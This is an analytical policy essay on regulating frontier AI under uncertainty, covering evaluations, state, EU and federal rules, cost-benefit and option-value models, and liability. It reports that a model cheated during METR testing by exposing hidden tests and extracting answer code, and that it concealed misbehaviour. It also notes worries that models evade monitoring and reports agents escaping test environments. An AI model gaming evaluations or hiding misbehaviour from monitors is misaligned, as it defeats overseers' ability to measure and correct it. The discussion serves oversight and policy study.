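# Regulating advanced AI under technical uncertainty and when tighter oversight helps

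## What regulators do not know and what tighter oversight means

Governments regulate advanced AI through laws, standards and official supervision. These apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and to frontier developers, the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such rules, and a bill is pending in the US Congress. Lawmakers write these rules under technical uncertainty because nobody can yet measure well what the models can do, how often their abilities will lead to damage, or how well the safeguards hold. A stricter rule may prevent a disaster, or its burdens may outweigh its benefits, and a legislature usually has to decide before the measurements improve.

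### An ability that nobody could measure

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, ran into the measurement problem in June 2026, when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can run unattended.

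The difficulty was cheating, which METR (2026) defines as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

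The estimate then depended on how METR scored these attempts. Marking them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding them removed the data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

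There is a case for each way of scoring. Counting an exploit as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly had the shortcut been closed, but counting it as a success means giving the model credit for engineering work it never did. For an official concerned about hacking, though, the exploit may be the ability that matters, and the most generous score the most relevant one. METR eventually judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so part of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

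### Three separate unknowns

Even a good time horizon would only describe what a system can do. Regulators would still not know how likely that ability is to cause harm or how good the safeguards are.

Likelihood depends on who has access to a model, what tools it has and what instructions it receives. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in a test may not hold in ordinary use. Counts of real incidents would help, but regulators have only a partial view of them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the European Commission received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.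 She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were doing.

Safeguards are harder to judge, because a clean record could mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had some overtly undesirable tendencies, including concealing misbehaviour, but was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported such incidents. It reasoned that the same monitoring would probably also find any more dangerous tendencies. Yet METR also wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. In METR's view, a test before release cannot distinguish a safer model from a more evasive one, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. The reassurance therefore seems fairly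 weak, since catching clumsy concealment is little evidence that the monitoring would catch skilled concealment.

Forecasts of catastrophe do not narrow the range of estimates of the risk from AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development that month, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax. None of these statements is a measured probability, and a legislator who took them all seriously could defend almost any figure from near zero to tens of percent.

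### Five dimensions of tightening

Tighter oversight here means any change that extends rules to more developers, applies them earlier, raises requirements, deepens inspections or increases penalties. Recent American and European rules include examples of each.

A rule's coverage is the set of firms it binds. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, sorts developers by revenue and AI spending, and reserves continuing outside assessment for "very large" ones. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists the thresholds for that group as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Lowering those thresholds would bring in more companies without changing any duties.

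The timing of a review can change even if its content does not. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a National Security Agency review before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review period that could be extended once by the same length, after which the developer could release the model even if the government had not finished.

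New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's 15 days, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The 72-hour period begins when the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer cannot postpone the report until its own investigation ends.

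Inspection can range from reading what a company publishes to examining its internal records. Illinois, for instance, adds independent audits to duties that otherwise resemble California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The rules differ most in their penalties. New York's Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, two hundred times New York's higher figure. The FRONTIER Act would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

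These regimes have no single ranking, because a law can be tight in one respect and loose in another. New York's law has the shorter deadline, but Illinois's has the more thorough inspection. The dimensions also depend on one another. For example, a heavy fine deters little if inspectors are unlikely to find the breach.

### Why companies may provide too little safety

Frontier developers have their own reasons to avoid disasters, because an accident would drive away customers, damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. The economic case for public rules is that these reasons may be too weak, and it has three parts.

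One is external harm, meaning damage to people other than the firm and its customers. A hospital whose network fails after an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer, and the product's price does not reflect the hospital's losses. The argument is much weaker when customers bear the harm and can foresee it, because they can buy elsewhere.

Limited liability weakens the threat of lawsuits because a firm can be made to pay no more than its assets, however much damage it causes. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of damage to outsiders. A $4 billion safeguard would halve that chance. Expected damage would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the public as a whole would gain $5 billion for $4 billion spent. But because the developer can never pay more than $50 billion, its expected bill would fall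 only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. A company that looked only at its accounts would not spend $4 billion to save $0.5 billion.

The remaining part is private information. Buyers, insurers and investors cannot reward the safer of two products if they cannot tell which it is, and the developer largely controls what they learn. METR did its evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not alter its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

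For these reasons, companies plausibly provide too little safety. A particular rule may still not improve matters, because it may miss the danger or impose burdens that outweigh the harm it prevents.

### A test for any rule

Four quantities decide that question. Let p be the probability that the harm would occur without the rule, H the loss if it occurred, e the share of the expected harm that the rule prevents, and C the full cost of the rule. C includes the companies' spending on compliance, the regulator's budget and the benefits that people lose when a useful product arrives late or never. The rule helps if

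p × e × H > C.

If p = 2%, H = 500 and C = 4, with H and C in the same unit, the expected harm without any rule is 0.02 × 500 = 10. A rule that prevents 30% of that harm saves 3 and costs 4, so it is not worth adopting. A rule that prevents 50% saves 5 at the same cost, so it is. The danger is the same in both cases, so the result depends on how much of the harm the rule prevents, and the break-even point is e = 0.4.

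For a decision taken once and for good, the inequality as it stands depends only on the average value of p. Uncertainty about p alone therefore justifies neither strict rules nor waiting for proof, although both claims are common. If officials think that p is as likely to be 1% as 3%, the rule with e = 0.5 saves either 2.5 or 7.5. The average is 5, which is what the rule would save if everyone knew p to be 2%.

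When both p and e are uncertain, multiplying their averages can give the wrong expected saving, because the two may be linked. For example, suppose that two situations are equally likely. In the mild one, p is 0.5% and the rule prevents 80% of the expected harm. In the dangerous one, p is 3.5% and the rule prevents only 20%, perhaps because more capable models evade the monitoring it requires. The averages are again 2% and 0.5, and multiplying them gives a saving of 5, which would justify the rule's cost of 4. But the rule saves 2 in the mild situation and 3.5 in the dangerous one, so the true expected saving is 2.75, which is less than the cost. METR's worry about models that learn to evade detection concerns this kind of link.

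The share e can also be negative, which means the safety rule backfires and leaves the product less safe than it would be with no rule. This can happen when engineers drop an effective precaution to satisfy a less effective one that the law requires. With e = −0.1, the rule in the example adds 1 to the expected harm, and the public still pays 4 for the rule. Raising p then makes the rule look worse, so the people most afraid of the technology have the strongest reason to oppose it.

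Tightening an existing rule is worthwhile only if the added saving exceeds the added cost. Suppose a stricter version raises e from 0.5 to 0.6 and C from 4 to 5.5. The stricter rule as a whole still saves more than it costs, 6 against 5.5. But the tightening adds only 1 to the saving and 1.5 to the cost, so the legislature would have done better to leave the rule unchanged.

Nobody knows the four numbers, and there may be no agreed value for the harm of a catastrophe, so the formula cannot reliably give a precise answer. It can still show what someone would have to believe to support the rule. With H = 500 and C = 4, a supporter who thinks e = 0.5 must believe that p exceeds 1.6%; at e = 0.3, p must exceed about 2.7%. Two legislators may then find that they agree about the danger but disagree about the rule. That dispute is narrower, and evidence about safeguards could help settle it.

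### The legal position in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans formal proceedings against the two companies over the summer's escapes of AI agents from test environments, and may open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The AI Act's exemption for some research activities is a legal difficulty, although the sources thought that the incidents could count as a failure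 of risk assessment during internal research.

In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. New York has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that some of the state's duties, including incident reporting, apply to all frontier developers, while only large ones must register and have public safety frameworks.

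Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President on 29 September. A company that broke its public promises might still face an action for deceptive practices, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out, and courts may come to treat the commitments as a standard of reasonable care. The signatories met officials on 3 December and accepted dates for the first steps, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. The government can also restrict models even though there is no federal licensing law. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access, an episode that the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls unprecedented.

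The FRONTIER Act has made little formal progress since its introduction on 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote possible in December. The November midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking the bill and may proceed without him, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The July version would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, whereas her revision would override only less stringent state laws. With a Republican still in the White House,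 Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Outside testing of very capable models, monitoring after release, incident reports |
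| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus independent audits |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; first steps due by 31 December 2026 | Internal controls, internal monitoring team, external auditor, board committee |
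| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House; under revision after the midterms | Published risk framework, incident reports, independent verification of the largest developers |

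## Acting early or waiting when harm cannot be undone

A legislature that doubts whether a rule passes the test p × e × H > C can also put off the decision. Waiting may bring a better estimate of p, the probability of harm, but the legislature may lose its chance to prevent the harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this conflict in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it became known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can change its course fairly cheaply but know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, companies and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

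Waiting improves the estimate of p but lowers e, the share of the expected harm that the rule can still prevent. With H = 500 and C = 4 as before, and e = 0.5, the rule breaks even at p = 1.6%. If three years of growing dependence on the technology cut e to 0.1, the break-even point rises to 8%. If officials learned during those years that p was 5%, they would know that the rule had been worth adopting at the start but no longer was.

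*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, gives a rough measure of how fast control can be lost. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. To keep the same check on developers, inspectors would have to cut the size of the smallest chip cluster they monitor to a third every year, for example from 27,000 chips to 1,000 over three years. The case for halting early also rests on the lack of any reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, but this same uncertainty prevents a government from knowing whether it is stopping one year too soon or twenty.

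### Precaution and its critics

One response to this dilemma is the precautionary principle. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes it as a doctrine from environmental and health policy that supports intervening before there is harm or conclusive proof of risk. In its mild form, the principle means only that a lack of proof does not justify inaction. Its strict form requires anyone who wants to take the risk to show first that the activity is safe.

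Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that the demanding form of the principle condemns action and inaction alike, because both carry risks. Suppose a regulator bars a medical AI system until its developer proves it harmless. Patients whose illness the system would have caught may die in the meantime, so the ban has not been proved harmless either. If the regulator applies the principle consistently, it can neither allow the system nor forbid it. In practice, people avoid this contradiction by focusing on the risks of the new technology and overlooking the risks of going without it.

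The precautionary principle fails as a complete rule for decisions because of this objection. But the two kinds of mistake may deserve different treatment, because a government can correct some mistakes later and not others. A regulator can lift a needless ban, although it cannot bring back patients who died while the ban lasted. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system), no regulator can recall the copies. A defensible form of precaution has to weigh which future options each choice rules out, and economists worked out how to do that in the 1970s.

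### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. A government can develop preserved land later, but it cannot restore a wilderness that it has built over. Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation has extra value if the government may learn more over time, even if the government is not averse to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He found that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often.

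The extra value is called option value, or quasi-option value in the environmental literature. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The OECD also points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, for example when firms buy equipment that has only one use. A licensing system for AI could impose similar costs, since companies would build testing departments around it and could not recover the money if the legislature later repealed it. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to delay a rule as well as a technology.

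The result is most secure when the choice is all or nothing. Economists have argued about how far it applies to choices about how much to do. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it holds more widely than most economists had recognised. But it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it yields nothing and causes a one-time, permanent loss of 150 once everyone has it. A regulator can allow full release now, wait one period, or allow release to a tenth of users and then decide about the rest. The small release brings a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the loss.

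| Policy | What the first period reveals | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | Too late to matter | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | +3 |
| Wait one period | The truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period | Nothing | No release | 0 |
| Release to a tenth of users | The truth | (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15) + 0.9 × 10 | 8.4 |

A regulator who asked only whether release has a positive expected value would approve it at +3. Henry identified this as a mistake, because waiting could be worth three times as much. Waiting gives up an expected benefit of 9 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 15, for a net gain of 6.

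The gain from waiting disappears if the regulator learns nothing in the meantime. Release in the second period would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6, because the danger is the same but only one period of benefit remains. The regulator would refuse, so waiting would yield 0 instead of the +3 expected from immediate full release. If only real use can show whether the danger exists, the small release is the best policy, since its expected loss in the first period is only 0.6.

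Most waiting falls between the two extremes. Let r be the probability that waiting reveals a harmful system to be harmful, and suppose that it never makes a safe system look harmful. A policy of releasing the system unless waiting reveals harm is then worth 9 − 15(1 − r), which exceeds 3 only if r is above 60%. METR had trouble measuring a single model in June 2026, which suggests that 60% is hard to reach, at least for dangers that a model might conceal.

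Limiting the small release to a tenth of users also does not limit the damage if one malicious user can cause the whole loss of 150. The policy is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 150 + 9 = −5.1. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, repeats a warning from earlier work on investment: a staged decision has option value only when its downside is limited and the decision-maker can still make a real choice at the end. Where those conditions hold, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar sequence for regulators, who would first choose between immediate release and a contained trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

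### If regulators learn as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. With some probability, the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

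Society learns by watching whether the disaster arrives. Let μ be the probability society currently assigns to a disaster coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. As long as nothing happens, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) per year. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so a disaster that is coming would take 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without a disaster, μ is about 13%, and after forty it is about 3%.

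A planner who cares about society as a whole moves a sector to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck there when disaster strikes. The sectors with the least to lose adopt it first. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot return to the old technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

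When the potential damage is large, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage grows along with capability. Faster growth also moves more of the technology's total value into the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller part of it. In sectors where the harm is smaller than the technology's benefits, the result reverses and a better technology should spread faster.

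In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. A ban can change the order if it covers only the sectors with the greatest potential for social harm and lasts until the risk has fallen. They prove that at least one such ban is better than no regulation, provided that companies in every sector bear less than the full damage.

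The figure of 40 years is an illustration, not a forecast. The two technologies start out equally productive, and at the lower growth rate the new one is only about 6% ahead after ten years, so little is lost by waiting at first. An AI system that already saves its users a lot of work would justify quicker adoption. More importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning proceeds at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but acknowledge that early use might speed up learning and leave that question for later work.

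### If only use teaches

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that a regulator can learn whether AI is harmful only if people use it. The regulator chooses what share of potential users will have AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm equals that share, so with no users the regulator learns nothing however long it waits.

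When adoption is reversible, this favours speed. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a period and, if harmful, does damage of 50 a period that ends when people stop using it. For a single period, a regulator should accept it only if the probability of harm, μ, is below 20%. With a second period to come, full adoption reveals the truth, and the regulator can keep a safe system or withdraw a harmful one. Ignoring discounting, the value is 10 − 50μ + 10(1 − μ), which stays positive until μ reaches 33%. A regulator who puts the risk at 30% should therefore accept an expected loss of 5 in the first period, because the information is worth 7 in the second. (The draft of January 2024 has a sign error in its general formula for this cut-off; the 33% comes from the payoffs.)

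Part of the precautionary motive returns when adoption is irreversible. The effect of learning on the best rate of adoption then depends on the regulator's starting point, as Gans summarises in a comparison with a world without learning. "Optimistic" here means that the expected benefit in a single period exceeds the expected damage.

| How the regulator learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
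|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower if optimistic; faster if pessimistic, unless the risk is very high |
| As time passes, or in the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

His rule for noticing harm also makes the small release in the two-period example much less valuable. A release to a share x of users is worth 9 − 6x − 15(1 − x)² if the regulator extends it to everyone after a quiet first period. The last term is the expected loss from extending a harmful system when the trial failed to expose the harm. Starting with a tenth of users is then worth −3.75, down from 8.4 in the original example. The regulator would do better to stay at a tenth throughout, which is worth 0.3. The best starting share is 80%, worth 3.6, which is only slightly better than full release.

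Small trials are this uninformative only because Gans ties detection directly to the share of users, a simplification that keeps his model tractable. A tenth of a popular chatbot's users is millions of people, who would soon find any common fault but might well miss one that depends on a rare combination of circumstances.

Gans is more cautious outside the model. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), his opinion piece, accepts that AI is likely to have unintended consequences that are hard to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. He may therefore largely agree with Acemoglu and Lensman about whether AI's consequences can be undone, but they disagree about where knowledge about those consequences comes from.

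### Which AI harms fit which assumption

Whether to act early or wait depends on the harm. A biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives poor financial advice fits the case for faster adoption fairly well. Laboratory tests can find the product's direct faults but are little help in predicting how employers and customers will change their behaviour in response. If the results are bad, the regulator can stop most of the harm by ordering the product's withdrawal. But Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that removing language models from secondary education may be impossible, even after it becomes clear that they damage learning.

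The case for delay applies to AI help with biological weapons, because specialists can test a model for this ability without releasing it to the public, and a single successful misuse could cause permanent loss. A limited public release is a poor experiment here, for the reason that produced −5.1 in the example. But a delay is useful only if somebody pays the specialists and gives them access to the model.

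When AI controls water or electricity supplies, operators learn how it interacts with other equipment by running it, but they may be unable to remove it once they have retired the older controls. That favours small trials on isolated networks, where a failure cannot spread.

Neither Acemoglu and Lensman's model nor Gans's fits concealed misbehaviour. In both, the absence of bad news counts as good news, which is sound only if a harmful system tends to show detectable signs of harm. If an AI system has learned to evade detection, as METR worries could happen, the regulator learns little from wider or longer use.

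Some harms also appear only at large scale and after enough time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue for capping how fast developers may scale up a technology. They allow for side effects that take time to appear and for later information that changes the meaning of earlier results, so a trial that looked clean in its first year may look different in its third.

### The 2023 pause letter as a test

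In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. No such pause took place, so the following years offer some evidence about how useful it would have been.

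On 2 June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the proposal seemed premature in hindsight. They argued that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers.

The first of those grounds was weaker than it looks, even when they wrote. In the two-period example, immediate release turns out well nine times in ten even though waiting may be worth three times as much, so a good outcome does not show that the decision was good. Three quiet years are also weak evidence about whether a rare disaster is coming. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, they lower its estimated probability from 20% to just under 18%.

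The public began to learn only in July 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped from test environments. These escapes are less serious than the permanent disaster in the models, but they make it harder to claim that scaling up has done no significant harm. They also happened during testing, which a regulator that controls only public release cannot oversee. The signatories' proposal targeted training, which comes before testing, and the escapes support that choice.

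The escapes do not show that a pause in 2023 would have helped. If a six-month pause from March 2023 had only delayed everything that followed, the same escapes would have begun around January 2027. The pause would have had lasting value only through what people learned or built during it. Researchers could have learned rather little about containing agents that did not yet exist. The escapes also support the other half of Koh and Sanguanmoo's judgment, that developers discovered some dangers by building more capable systems.

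Governments could, however, have begun work on outside audits, incident reporting and powers of inspection without knowing what the models of 2026 would do. These measures have come late. The Commission's enforcement powers began only after the first escapes, and Illinois's audits have yet to start. The events since July therefore barely change the judgment on the pause, but they strengthen the case for the preparations that the signatories wanted to make during it.

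A pause can also come too early politically. If it produces no visible results, governments may be less willing to try again when the danger is closer. The technical loss from starting early can be small. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a twelve-month pause for safety research and finds that starting immediately is best when the knowledge gained stays useful. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete and later research is up to three times as productive, the best time to start is about nine months later. Waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting immediately. A pause in 2023 would have been early by years, however, and much more of the knowledge might have become obsolete.

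### When harm spreads faster than evidence

Kolt and colleagues make a different argument for early action. They treat AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts in which a small fault can set off a cascade. A flaw in one general-purpose model, for instance, can appear in every product built on it. When harm spreads like this, they argue, the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, because the harm may be impossible to contain by the time regulators have complete information. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border does the most good while doctors still know little about the disease. They add that delay often multiplies the damage, while the drawbacks of early action usually only add up.

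Suppose a regulator hears of a possible flaw in a widely used AI agent. There is a 10% chance that the flaw is real. If it is, total damage is now 1 unit and will double every week. Emergency restrictions would stop the damage from growing but cost 3 units a week, and an investigation takes ten weeks. Restricting the agent during the investigation would therefore cost 30 units. Without restrictions, damage would reach 1,024 units if the flaw is real, so the expected extra damage is 0.1 × 1,023, or about 102 units. The regulator should restrict the agent, even though nine in ten such alarms are false.

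Small changes to the assumptions reverse this conclusion. If damage rises by 1 a week instead of doubling, the expected extra damage is only 1. If it doubles for five weeks and then stops because the flaw has reached every connected system, the expected extra damage is 3.1. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, it is about 10. In each case the restrictions do more harm than they prevent. Rapid early growth alone is therefore a weak argument for early restrictions, because the growth must also last for most of the investigation and the alarms must be right reasonably often.

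Epidemiologists can estimate both from past outbreaks. AI regulators have no comparable record, and Kolt and colleagues rely largely on hypothetical cases, such as a flawed trading tool or a malfunctioning controller at a wastewater plant. They accept that the argument needs testing in specific settings, and they consider it central how connected an AI system is to other systems. Their claim about costs suits a temporary safeguard better than a long ban, because improvements build on one another, so the losses from years of delay can also compound.

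The pandemic comparison supports acting early in an incident, but not early in the life of a technology. Closing a border in the first week of an outbreak is a very different policy from restricting travel for years in case a virus appears. The argument from complexity is therefore a good argument for powers that a regulator can use within days, such as the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market, but a much weaker one for a general halt before any such harm has been seen. It also gives a reason to care about reporting deadlines. If damage doubles every week, it grows by about a third in the 72 hours that New York allows for an incident report, and to more than four times its original level in the 15 days that California allows.

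## Liability, taxes, staged approval and speed limits

A government can regulate AI by making developers pay for damage after it occurs, taxing them in advance, requiring permission before release, or limiting how fast they may scale a technology up. The choice matters largely because a frontier developer usually knows more about its system than the regulator does, may think the danger is much smaller, and could cause more damage than it could pay for.

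### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability, which makes a firm pay after an accident, and regulation, which controls its conduct beforehand. The factors are who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

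Liability works better than regulation when the firm knows more than the regulator, because a court can let the firm choose its precautions and make it pay for the resulting harm. Frontier developers hold the training records, internal tests and usage logs, which seems to favour liability. But their knowledge advantage is smaller if companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, as Virkkunen reported. Governments may also know more than developers about certain harms, including what prevents a terrorist group from making a pathogen.

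Limited liability, by contrast, leads a firm to spend too little on safety, because the firm can't lose more than its assets. A firm with assets of 10 and a 5% chance of causing damage of 100 expects to pay 0.5, although the expected loss to society is 5. Limited liability also distorts the choice between safeguards. Halving the probability of the accident is worth 0.25 to the firm. Cutting the damage from 100 to 20, perhaps with a system that quickly shuts down a runaway agent, would reduce society's expected loss by 4 but is worth nothing to the firm, since an accident would still take all its assets.

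Compulsory insurance could partly solve this problem. An insurer able to pay 100 would charge a premium of at least 5 and might lower it for firms that adopt safeguards. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, which suggests they cannot price the risk either.

A firm may also escape a lawsuit. Disinformation can harm millions of people, each too slightly to make suing worthwhile, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If victims could bring a successful claim in only 40% of cases, the firm's expected payment would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Courts sometimes make up for missed cases by awarding more than the actual damage. Here they would have to award 250, which would not increase the payment from a firm that already cannot pay 100.

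Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after somebody suffers harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, compares regulation with negligence law, under which an injurer pays only if it took too little care. Regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm has occurred. If 1,000 application developers each have a 1% chance of causing an accident in a year, courts would examine about ten cases, while a regulator that checked every developer would make 1,000 inspections. The saving matters much less for frontier developers, because there are few of them.

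Shavell concluded that liability suits typical accidents and that governments should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. By the same reasoning, liability can deal with a faulty customer-service agent whose owner is solvent and easy to identify, but it is a poor defence against AI that helps someone make biological weapons. In Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care, and using both is generally better. A minimum standard constrains firms that could not pay for the harm they cause, while liability gives solvent firms that pose unusual dangers a reason to exceed the standard. Liability no longer provides that reason if the law treats compliance with the standard as a complete defence.

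### A price or a limit

A government can also charge firms for scale, for example by taxing each user or unit of computation, or it can cap scale. Martin Weitzman, an American economist, compared the two methods in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) for a regulator that does not know the firm's costs.

In a version for AI, let q be the scale of a deployment. The developer's gain from one more unit of scale is a + ε − bq. The regulator knows a and b, but only the developer knows ε, which averages zero and has variance σ². One more unit of scale does damage of dq to other people. Under a tax the developer adjusts its scale to ε, whereas a cap holds it at the level that is best on average. The expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

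Δ = σ²(b − d) / (2b²).

The tax is better if the developer's gains from further scale shrink faster than the damage grows (b > d), and the cap is better if the damage grows faster (d > b). The amount of uncertainty, σ², affects how much the choice matters but not which instrument is better.

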